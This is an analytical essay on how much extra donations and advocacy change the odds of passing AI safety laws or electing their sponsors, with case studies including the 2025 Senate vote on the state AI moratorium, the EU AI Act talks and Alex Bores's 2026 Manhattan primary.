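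*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, warns that it may not help for a donor to reason as part of a group from the start, as some would recommend, because the best arguments against one person's effort often count equally against the group's. They do for a bill with 40 expected votes, where ten donors giving a million each would raise the chance of passage only to 0.04%, but not for a bill with 50, where the same ten would raise it to 50%.

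For cases where a group could succeed, Freiman proposes a refund pact like the one offered to Oliver and colleagues' homeowners, with a bonus added. Donors who pledge, say, $5,000 each to an advocacy group get back $5,200 if pledges fall short of $10 million. This removes the risk of giving alone, but Freiman stipulates that $10 million is enough to pass the reform. When nobody knows the threshold, the organisers have to decide what chance of passage to aim for. For the bill at *m* = 50 with a standard deviation of 3, raising $10 million gives a 50% chance of passage and raising $15 million gives 95%.

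### The hidden zero

So far each donated dollar has become a dollar of extra campaigning. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The Hidden Zero Problem*, argue that this often fails. They write the good done per dollar donated as a product of three factors:

- the change in good per change in the charity's activity
- the change in activity per change in the charity's budget
- the change in the budget per change in the donation

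If any of the three is zero, the donation does nothing. Charity evaluators concentrate on the first two, so a zero in the third is easy to miss. Budolfson and Spears's main example is billionaires who top up charities to a fixed target. If a foundation has decided that a group will have $20 million this year, it gives $1,000 less when an ordinary donor gives $1,000.

The argument applies to advocacy, where a few large donors fund much of the work. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to support the 60-vote bill at *m* = 57, and a large funder responds by giving $900,000 less. The campaign gains only $100,000, and the probability of passage rises by 0.8 percentage points instead of the 9.4 the donor expected.

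The funder still has the other $900,000, however, and will spend it on something. The donor has lost little if the funder's next project is almost as good, but nearly everything if the money goes to personal luxuries. A careful donor would therefore ask the large funder, or the group, what happens to the budget when new money arrives. This is less of a problem when giving to candidates, because legal limits on contributions stop a single rich donor from filling the whole gap, though contributions to super PACs have no such limit.

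The second factor can also be close to zero. A lobbying group that already meets every undecided senator may have no good use for another $1 million before the vote. The first factor can be small if the law is badly drafted or officials never enforce it.

### What studies of lobbying say about the slope

Measuring *F*′ for actual bills is hard, because nobody can observe the same bill with and without an extra million dollars. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) uses data on federal energy legislation and the energy industry's lobbying in the 110th US Congress (2007–2009) to estimate a model in which firms choose how much to spend to change a policy's chance of enactment. The spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance, but the firms' average return was still over 130%.

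The two findings fit together because the policies were worth so much. If a tax credit is worth $1 billion to an industry, lobbying that raises its chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 million. Advocates for laws on catastrophic risk usually reason the same way, putting a very high value on *B* and accepting a small *F*′. But their case depends heavily on a value of *B* that nobody can check, whereas an energy company can estimate how a tax credit would affect its profits.

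Kang's 130% is an average return, measured in profit to the firms rather than benefit to the public. A firm that spends sensibly stops when the next dollar of lobbying brings in only a dollar. Its average return can be far higher than its return on that last dollar, so the 130% gives little idea of what a new entrant's next dollar would earn.

Studies of successful campaigns mislead even more. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) estimated a 22,000% return for companies that had lobbied for a 2004 tax break on foreign earnings. But Congress had passed that tax break, so the estimate leaves out money spent on campaigns that failed. If a thousand groups each spend $1 million on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a law worth $1 billion, on average one of them wins and appears to have made a thousandfold return, while the thousand together only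 break even.

If returns were anywhere near 22,000%, companies would have reason to spend far more than they do. Gordon Tullock posed this puzzle in 1972, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) took it up. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, when the federal budget was nearly $2 trillion. Most corporate donors gave much less than the law allowed. The paper also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions affect how legislators vote. In three cases out of four, the effect was statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign.

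They conclude that most campaign contributions are a form of consumption. People give small sums because they enjoy taking part or care about the result, and do not expect a return. If so, the small amount of money in politics does not show that the next dollar would do a lot of good. A profit-seeking company that could buy a valuable law cheaply would presumably have done so already. Advocates therefore have reason to doubt very high estimates of *F*′, at least for contributions to candidates. This argument is weaker for public-interest lobbying, because no company profits from funding it.

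The insignificant results do not show that the slope is zero either. Suppose that a certain amount of lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 11%. A researcher would need about 15,000 bills with the lobbying and 15,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the law were worth $1 billion, that one-point increase would still have an expected value of $10 million.

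An average effect can also hide large differences between bills. Take 100 bills that follow the 60-vote example with a standard deviation of 3, where 95 are expected to get 50 votes and five are expected to get 57. Spending a million dollars on each bill adds 0.09 points in the first group and 9.4 in the second. A researcher who averaged all 100 would find an effect of less than 0.6 points and might reasonably call it very small. A donor who could identify the five close bills would get about 17 times that effect per dollar.

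## Majorities and vetoes: how votes turn support into law

A bill with 60 likely votes in the Senate is close to becoming law only if it can also get through the House and past the president. A donor looking for close bills therefore needs to estimate a bill's chances at every stage.

### The path of a federal bill

A US federal bill has to cross four main thresholds:

1. **Committee.** Each house refers a new bill to a committee, which must vote to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides whether that vote takes place, and most bills die here. House members can force a bill out by petition, but they need 218 signatures.
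2. **House majority.** The bill needs its 218 votes, and the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor.
3. **Senate debate.** A simple majority can pass a bill, but senators can prolong the debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending the debate takes 60 of the 100 senators.
4. **President.** The president can sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of both houses, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

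Both houses must also pass the same text, so a change in one sends the bill back to the other.

The chance of becoming law is the product of the chances at each stage:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

If each is 50%, *P* is 6.25%. Now suppose that a campaign raises the chance of getting out of committee from 50% to 60%. What that achieves depends on the other three stages:

| Chances at the other three stages | *P* before | *P* after | Points added |
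|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 36.5% | 43.7% | 7.3 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 7.5% | 1.25 |
| 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.125% | 0.15% | 0.025 |

The same success in committee is worth almost 300 times as much in the first row as in the last. If a president is certain to veto a bill and Congress is certain not to override, winning over the committee does nothing for the bill's chances of becoming law this year.

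Multiplying the stages' probabilities also makes returns convex, even if each probability rises linearly with spending. Raising all four from 50% to 60% adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of passage, while raising them all from 80% to 90% adds nearly 25.

The calculation is easy to misuse because the four stages are not independent. Suppose party leaders back half of all bills, and those bills have an 80% chance of clearing each stage, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, but about 21% of all bills become law, more than three times the 6% found by multiplying the averages. Each *p* should therefore be the chance that the particular bill clears a stage, given that it has cleared the earlier ones.

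### Why blocking is easier than passing

Each of these stages is a veto point, where one person or body can stop the bill by refusing. Opponents can choose which stage to block it at, so supporters have to win at all of them.

Suppose that $1 million moves any stage by 10 percentage points in either direction, that all four stages start at 50%, and that each side has $4 million. With no opposition, supporters would do best to spread their money evenly, which would raise every stage to 60% and the bill's chance of passing to 13%. Opponents can then spend all their money on one stage, pushing it down to 20% and the bill's chance to 4.3%, which is lower than if neither side had spent anything.

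Blocking has two disadvantages. Stopping a bill that has a 6% chance of passing lowers that chance by only 6 percentage points, which means much of the money spent on killing bills goes to bills that would have died anyway. Opponents also have to win every time the bill comes back, while supporters need to win only once, because the law then stays in force until a repeal gets through the same four stages.

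### The legislators who matter

The thresholds also determine whose support is worth seeking. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

The 100 senators can be ranked from senator 1, who wants the least regulation of AI, to senator 100, who wants the most. A bill that adds regulation needs 60 votes. The 60 most willing senators are numbers 41 to 100, so senator 41 is pivotal. If the president opposes the bill, it needs 67 votes, and senator 34 is pivotal. A bill that removes regulation, which this president would sign, needs senators 1 to 60, so senator 60 is pivotal. If current policy lies between what senator 34 wants and what senator 60 wants, neither kind of bill can pass. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. Senators 50 and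 51, who would decide a simple majority vote, fall inside it, so winning them over would not be enough to pass either kind of bill.

The model also predicts how far policy moves when a bill passes. Suppose strictness is measured from 0 to 100, the pivotal senator wants 40, and the median senator wants 55. If the present law is at 38, the pivotal senator will accept nothing stricter than 42, which is as far from 40 as 38 is. If the present law is at 20, the pivotal senator will accept anything up to 60, so the median senator gets 55. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also describe a moderate status quo as hard to move, but add that when policy does swing, it often swings dramatically.

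On this reasoning, a strong federal AI law should be fairly easy to pass, since the present law is so thin. Congress has not passed one, so either the pivotal senators want little regulation or something outside the model is blocking it. The most likely obstacle outside the model is party leadership, to which Krehbiel gives little weight. A Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor even if most members support it. But Krehbiel's claim that gridlock persists when one party controls both Congress and the White House fits 2025 and 2026 well. Republicans held both, but their 53 senators were seven short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

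### Why a bare majority can cost more

Extra votes on the floor don't change the outcome, but it can help to secure more promises than necessary beforehand, because opponents can still talk supporters out of them. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model two rival vote buyers who move in turn. They find that if the losing side always gets a last chance to buy votes away from the winner's coalition, a bare majority is generally not the cheapest coalition to buy.

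Take a committee of five members who have no view of their own on a bill that needs three votes. The bill's supporters make their offers first. Its opponents, who will spend up to $6 million to defeat it, then make theirs. "Offers" here can mean campaign help, favours or changes to the text. To be safe, the supporters must make it cost at least $6 million to break their majority:

| Members in the coalition | Members the opponents must win over | Offer needed to each | Total cost |
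|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $6 million | $18 million |
| 4 | 2 | $3 million | $12 million |
| 5 | 3 | $2 million | $10 million |

Two extra supporters cut the bill's cost almost in half. But the largest coalition isn't always the cheapest. If the fifth member dislikes the bill and wants another $5 million to support it, paying all five costs $15 million, and a coalition of four is cheapest.

The result depends on the opponents having money and moving last. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found that Groseclose and Snyder had misstated the condition under which bare majorities form. The two acknowledged the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and corrected it with an extra assumption. The correction doesn't change the arithmetic for the five-member committee. For an advocate, the useful threshold is often a few votes above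 the legal one, so it may be worth spending money to win a 61st or 62nd promise in the Senate.

### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium had come close to becoming law, and the House had passed it as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

Its sponsors chose that bill because Congress can pass budget bills through reconciliation, which limits Senate debate so that 50 votes and the vice president's tie-breaker are enough. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. The House version banned state regulation of AI outright. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they refrained from regulating AI for ten years (The Texas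 Tribune, 2025). On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this version complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive.

The ruling mattered because an amendment could win a majority and still fail. During the same overnight session, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a tax deduction for parents who teach their children at home, but the amendment failed because a Democrat had objected under the budget rules and setting the objection aside took 60 votes.

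The budget route also reversed the usual advantage of the blocking side. The moratorium was already in a bill that Republican leaders were determined to pass, so opponents of the moratorium had to win a vote to remove it. Because an amendment fails on a tie, they needed 51 votes, which meant all 47 Democrats and four Republicans.

On June 27 the Tribune named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Most Democrats appeared ready to vote with them. If every Democrat did, they would have 51 votes, the minimum for a majority. Americans for Responsible Innovation was pressing members of Congress to drop the moratorium, and another nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, was preparing advertisements for conservative viewers in Washington. The American Innovators Network, which supported the moratorium, was contacting Senate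 offices, making calls, and sending emails and texts.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that consumer groups, unions and faith organisations also opposed it. So did parents whose children had died as a result of online harms.

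Conservatives may have mattered most, because the missing votes were Republican. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Davis was working against the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who both backed the moratorium.

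On Sunday, June 29, Cruz seemed to have solved the problem by making a deal with Blackburn. The new text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the pause to five years and spared general state laws on matters such as children's safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* argued that this phrase would invite litigation and that the new text failed to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how advocacy groups seized on the loophole, warning that Tennessee, Blackburn's own state, would lose its protections for children and artists.

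Blackburn backed out on Monday and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. A reporter quoted in the blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium that night. With 47 Democrats, that would make 50, one short of what the amendment needed. Davis insisted there were more than three.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise, saying on the Senate floor that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had kept to it. He remarked that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, which took place after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP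 bill after complaints from states* that only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

The policy analyst Neil Chilson, also quoted in the blog post, attributed the lopsided result to a decision by Republican leaders. In his account, Blackburn's reversal had thrown Republicans into disorder just before the vote on the whole bill, and a unanimous vote would reunite them and signal that the tally did not show the real level of support. He called the outcome a "really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Cruz's request for a voice vote fits this account. So does the final vote on the budget bill, which passed the Senate 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie, because the leaders had no votes to lose over a side issue.

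The final margin is a very misleading guide to the campaign's value. If we apply the earlier formula to an expected 50 votes, a threshold of 51 and a standard deviation of 3, the amendment had a 37% chance of passing, and one more expected vote would have added 13 percentage points. With an expected 99 votes, one more would have added nothing. The outcome was probably still uncertain on Monday evening, so effort spent on the last few Republicans had a high expected return, even though the final tally makes it look pointless. It is harder to say how much credit any one group deserves, because Blackburn heard from governors, artists, parents and advocacy organisations within a few days, and we can't observe what would have happened without one of them.

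The case also fits Groseclose and Snyder's model. If the count of three was right, Cruz had no Republican to spare, and the moratorium's opponents were able to attack the deal after he made it.

### Later attempts at preemption

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them. After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

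Proposed preemption periods had fallen from ten years to five to three, as Krehbiel's model would suggest when sponsors need votes from legislators further from their own position. Outside the budget process, the 53 Republicans would need at least seven Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate.

The executive branch cannot easily preempt state AI laws without Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress had passed no general preemption of those laws by early December 2026, a month after voters elected a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

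### A blocking minority in the EU

Most European Union laws need a qualified majority in the Council, where the member states' governments vote. At least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also agree.

In late 2023 the EU's AI Act nearly lost its provisions on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, because of this rule. Negotiators were close to a deal when Germany, France and Italy turned against any such provisions at a Council working group on November 9. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, and says that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.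 On November 18 the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded that the Council would foreseeably have no qualified majority for the rules. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states represent about 53%, well short of the 65% required.

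GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) went further and described the three as able to form a blocking minority. But under the EU treaties, a blocking minority must include at least four states, whatever the objectors' population, so the three needed one more government. Any fourth state would have been enough, even Malta, with about 0.1% of the EU's population. A fifth or sixth objector would have added nothing to the legal power to block.

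The three governments could use this power without calling a vote. Negotiations were still stuck on November 27, and the next round was due on December 6. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) noted that Parliament would soon dissolve for the 2024 elections, so a long delay might have had the same effect as a formal block.

But Parliament also had a veto and rejected leaving foundation models out, so neither side could get a law on its own terms. On December 8 the negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text, so here, too, the final vote was unanimous even though the outcome had been uncertain.

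### When one person decides

An executive order needs only the president's signature, so it depends on one chance instead of the four that multiply for a bill. In May 2026 the Trump administration had prepared an order on government testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but pulled back because it might "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump signed a similar order on June 2.

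The executive order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

A decision like this has a very sharp threshold that is hard for advocates to see. There is no whip count, and on the morning of May 21 a well-informed observer would probably have put the chance of a signature above 90%. Money is also a poor measure of effort. A few people with access to the president may be able to change the outcome in an afternoon, while a large public campaign may never reach him. An extra million dollars is therefore worth little to a group without access, and perhaps not much more to a group that already has it.

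Orders are also easier to undo. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the new framework closely resembles a mandatory requirement in a Biden order that Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Biden had signed it in October 2023, so it lasted less than 15 months.

An order's low threshold can be weighed against its short life. Suppose an order has a 50% chance of being signed and would last two years, while a law with the same content has a 6.25% chance of passing because its bill must clear four hurdles, each with a 50% chance. The order gives one expected year of protection, and the law would have to last 16 years to match it. If the law made the testing compulsory and so did four times as much good each year, it would have to last only four years.

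## Elections: what a campaign dollar was worth in a 2026 primary

An election tests threshold reasoning more cleanly than a bill does, because officials count the votes and publish the margin. On June 23, 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, chose their candidate to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. The district votes so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat in November. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and an author of the RAISE Act, one of the few state laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

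On October 20, 2025, the day Bores entered the race, Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, published an estimate of his chances. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and thought that another $85,000 in donations that day would raise that chance by one percentage point. Advocates rarely publish such explicit estimates of what additional money would achieve.

### How Neyman built the estimate

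A donation changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer votes than the donation brings in. To estimate what a donation was worth, Neyman therefore needed the chance of a narrow loss and the cost of gaining each additional vote.

| Input | Neyman's value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the top two | Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 30 points | 3.3% chance of a margin under one point |
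| Bores is in the top two | 2 in 3 | 2.2% |
| Bores is the one behind | 1 in 2 | 1.1% chance of losing by under one point |
| Second model of the vote shares | Replaces the 1.1% | 1.45% |
| Turnout | 90,000, so 1,000 votes are 1.1 points | 1.6% chance of losing by under 1,000 votes |
| Price of a vote | $300 | $300,000 for 1,000 votes, or about $190,000 per percentage point of winning chance |
| Early-money bonus | 2.5 times on launch day | About $75,000 per point |
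| Opponents' response | Gifts are 10% less effective | About $85,000 per point |

The second model drew vote shares at random around Neyman's best guesses (35% for Lasher, 25% for Bores, 15% for city councillor Erik Bottcher, and the rest split among other candidates) and counted how often Bores lost by less than a percentage point. Neyman started with a price of $100 per vote, a figure campaign experts often mention for primaries, and tripled it mainly because New York is expensive.

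The early-money bonus reflects the preference of politicians and unions for endorsing candidates who look able to win, which they judge partly by fundraising. An early dollar therefore attracts support that advertising could not buy. Neyman set the bonus at 2 for the rest of 2025, which made a point cost about $105,000. The last row allows for the chance that a well-funded Bores would provoke more spending by Leading the Future, the industry super PAC network.

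Because the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 30 points, each extra vote raises the chance of winning by the same amount. This is the linear case from the earlier discussion of unknown thresholds. Neyman warned that the linear relationship has limits, and that $8.5 million would not take Bores from 0% to 100%.

The donation rules helped early donors. Each could give $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and would get the second $3,500 back if Bores lost the primary, so that half had an 80% chance of costing the donor almost nothing. Neyman thought that 50–60% of the value of an early gift came from making the campaign look strong, which the second half did just as well as the first.

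### A wide range around the price

Michael Dickens later rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language that calculates with ranges. He agreed with the model's structure, but his 50% interval for the cost of raising the chance of winning by one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000 for gifts made after launch day. Neyman's interval, for gifts made on launch day, was $40,000 to $170,000.

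Most of the width of Dickens's estimate came from the price of a vote, for which his upper quartile was ten times his lower one. He called his figures for the early-money bonus and the opponents' response "completely made up", and suspected that 10% was too low for the opponents' response. He thought another five to ten hours of reading could have narrowed his range for the price of a vote.

A wide range of possible prices is not in itself a reason to refuse to donate. Suppose a point is equally likely to cost $36,000 or $380,000. Then $380,000 buys either 10.6 points or one point, an average of 5.8, or about $66,000 per point. That is far below the midpoint of $208,000 because the low price contributes most of the expected gain, although a disappointing result is still as likely as a good one.

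### The price rises as the vote approaches

In April 2026 Neyman raised Bores's chance of winning to 30%, in line with prediction markets, but lowered his estimate of how much a donation would help. He now thought $3,500 would bring in about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups had spent much more, so new money was reaching voters who had already seen plenty of advertising.

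A commenter noticed that a footnote described the new figure as slightly larger than the original one, although at $85,000 per point, $3,500 buys about 0.04 points, four times the original figure. Neyman replied that he had meant only that a close result had become more likely, and he expanded the footnote.

The two figures are consistent because a gift's effect on the chance of winning depends on both the number of votes it buys and the value of each vote. On launch day, $3,500 bought about 12 votes at $300 each, and the bonus, less the allowance for opponents, made these worth about 26. By April the same gift bought five. But because the race had stayed close, 1,000 votes now added at least 2 points to the chance of winning, up from 1.6. The roughly fivefold fall in votes and the small rise in the value of each vote together produce the fourfold drop in the gift's effect.

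Smith, who volunteered for Bores, made similar estimates shortly before the vote:

| Date and source | Votes from $3,500 | Votes needed for one point | Cost of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Neyman | 26, counting the bonus | 625 | $85,000 |
| April 2026, Neyman | 5 | Up to 500 | Up to $350,000 |
| June 2026, Smith | 4 | 250 | About $220,000 |

The curve from dollars to votes is concave, so the neglectedness rule describes it well, and an early gift to a poor campaign buys the most votes. The curve from votes to victory is the smoothed step, which gets steeper if the polls stay close. Between April and June, on these figures, that steepening outweighed the diminishing returns in votes.

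Volunteers' time can be valued the same way. Smith estimated that a good canvasser gained a third of a vote per hour, so 750 hours would add one point. Based on Smith's June estimate of what donations achieved, an hour of that canvasser's time was worth about $290 in donations, or about $90 for a canvasser who gained a tenth of a vote. Neyman, who expected one vote for every five to ten hours, advised people to volunteer if they valued their time at under $100 an hour. Smith also doubted that canvassing had reached diminishing returns, because volunteers on ordinary street corners did almost as well as volunteers anywhere except the best corners.

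Neyman's next choice after Bores was Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Wiener's campaign for a House seat faced two thresholds. California's top two primary finishers advance to the general election regardless of party, so a candidate must first advance and then win in November. The general election can be competitive even in a heavily Democratic district. Neyman therefore recommended the full $7,000 for Wiener, but by April only $3,500 for Bores, because money for the general election could no longer meaningfully help Bores.

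### The result and the money

Lasher won by about 39.1% to 35.0%, a margin of roughly 5,000 votes. That implies a turnout of about 120,000, a third more than Neyman assumed. The race was also closer than he had reason to expect. If every margin from 0 to 30 points was equally likely, the chance of one this small was only 14%.

At April's price of $700 a vote, closing the gap would have taken about $3.5 million. At launch-day rates it would have taken about $670,000, if later dollars had won as many votes as the first ones. Smith had estimated that 100 people giving the $7,000 maximum on the first day would raise the chance of winning by about eight points. At launch-day rates, their $700,000 would have been just enough to change the actual result, but one of those donors giving alone would not have changed it.

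Totals for outside spending depend on which committees are counted. Stan gives about $15 million for Bores from the Public First network, which favours stronger safeguards, and more than $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, counting all the super PACs that back safety rules, not only Public First's. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks together.

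Much of this money came late. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. The day before the vote, WYSU (2026) reported a little over $15 million in total. If Neyman and Smith were right about early money, most of the $27 million arrived when it was worth least.

By Stan's and Rogelberg's totals, AI-linked groups spent about twice as much for Bores as against him. But Rogelberg reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher, Bores's main rival. That brings the money against Bores or for Lasher to $18 million, almost equal to the $19 million for Bores.

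The totals also suggest that $700 a vote is too low an estimate for super PACs. At that price, $19 million would have bought 27,000 votes, nearly two thirds of the 43,000 or so that Bores received. He already had a legislative record, endorsements and a campaign of his own, so super PACs almost certainly paid far more for each vote. Neyman had expected something like this, estimating that a super PAC's dollar was worth about a quarter as much as a dollar donated early, because super PACs cannot coordinate with a campaign and their money does little to attract endorsements.

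### Did the attacks help Bores?

The estimate assumes that opponents' money lowers Bores's chances. But by April, Neyman had come to think that Leading the Future's attacks had raised them by drawing favourable national coverage. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, made the same argument and added that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks.

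The evidence that attack advertising helped Bores is thin. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that a March poll, taken after $1.95 million of attack ads, put him at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. But the poll came from Public First Action, which was backing him, and other things had also made him better known by then. Smith, meanwhile, met voters on the street who had turned against Bores because of the ads. The ads may have both gained and lost him support, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

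Leading the Future may not have needed to change the result. Neyman thought the network targeted Bores, an underdog, so that it could take credit for his defeat and frighten other politicians away from AI safety laws. Smith describes a precedent in which the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California before she lost. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026). A donor who wants to frighten politicians cares about how they interpret the result, not whether the spending decided it. But the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and Calvin took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the loss.

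### What one loss can show

Neyman estimated that Bores had a 70–80% chance of losing, so the loss is weak evidence against that estimate. Suppose one donor thought in October that Bores had a 20% chance of winning, and another thought he had a 5% chance. The loss had a probability of 80% on the first view and 95% on the second. Someone who considered the two donors equally likely to be right before the vote should afterwards put only a 54% probability on the more pessimistic one being right.

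The margin of Bores's loss is better evidence than the loss itself. If the pessimist had expected the margin to fall anywhere from 0 to 60 points, a gap of about four points was twice as likely on Neyman's view, which would shift even odds to two to one in Neyman's favour. Smith predicted before the vote that many people would feel short-changed if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, and argued that they would be wrong. No single donor's money would have changed the result of a comfortable win or a comfortable loss.

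Close races are common enough to take seriously. Smith finds that about 2% of primaries for open House seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer. Neyman's assumption that margins are evenly spread implies a rate under 0.4% for a district with 90,000 voters. Smith's figure would be higher if most primaries have far fewer voters than Manhattan's, since 100 votes would then be a larger share of the total.

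The result is almost no help in estimating the most important input, the price of a vote, because nobody can know how many votes Bores would have received with less money. Smith roughly estimates this price from Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points until a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Josh Turek, who then won by about 25. Smith attributes a swing of 75,000 votes to the money, or $130 a vote, and raises the estimate to $200 to allow for other causes.

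The case is suggestive, but Smith picked it because the polls moved so much, and a super PAC may choose a candidate who is already rising. Even if the spending caused the whole shift, and votes moved in proportion to it, the first $3.75 million would have tied the race and the other $6.25 million would only have widened Turek's win.

### The winner had backed the same law

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios, and supports a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he said neither group of AI companies would set his agenda and, Rogelberg reports, promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores.

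The value of a victory is the difference between what the two candidates would do in office. Neyman argued that Bores would make AI safety his first priority and might be the only member of the House to do so, whereas a sympathetic colleague can support the same bills without putting much effort into them. If Lasher does three quarters as much for AI safety as Bores would have, the gain from electing Bores was a quarter of what it would have been against an opponent with no interest in the subject, and a dollar given to him did a quarter as much good. Leading the Future's spending also achieved less for this reason, since its $8 million went to helping one supporter of regulation beat another.

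### The November midterms

The Manhattan primary took a large share of the year's AI money. Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two main networks. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that most of the year's $79 million was spent before November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

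Threshold reasoning gives some support for spending in primaries, where fewer people vote and party loyalty does not settle most votes in advance. One participant in the discussion of Neyman's estimate guessed that an extra vote in a toss-up general election costs about $2,500, eight times his figure for the Manhattan primary. The same reasoning weighs against giving money to a candidate who is certain to win in November, since it would barely change the chance of winning.

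The candidate the industry backed most heavily in a competitive general election lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. As of late October, she had received $4.5 million in pro-AI support, more than three times as much as any other candidate (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

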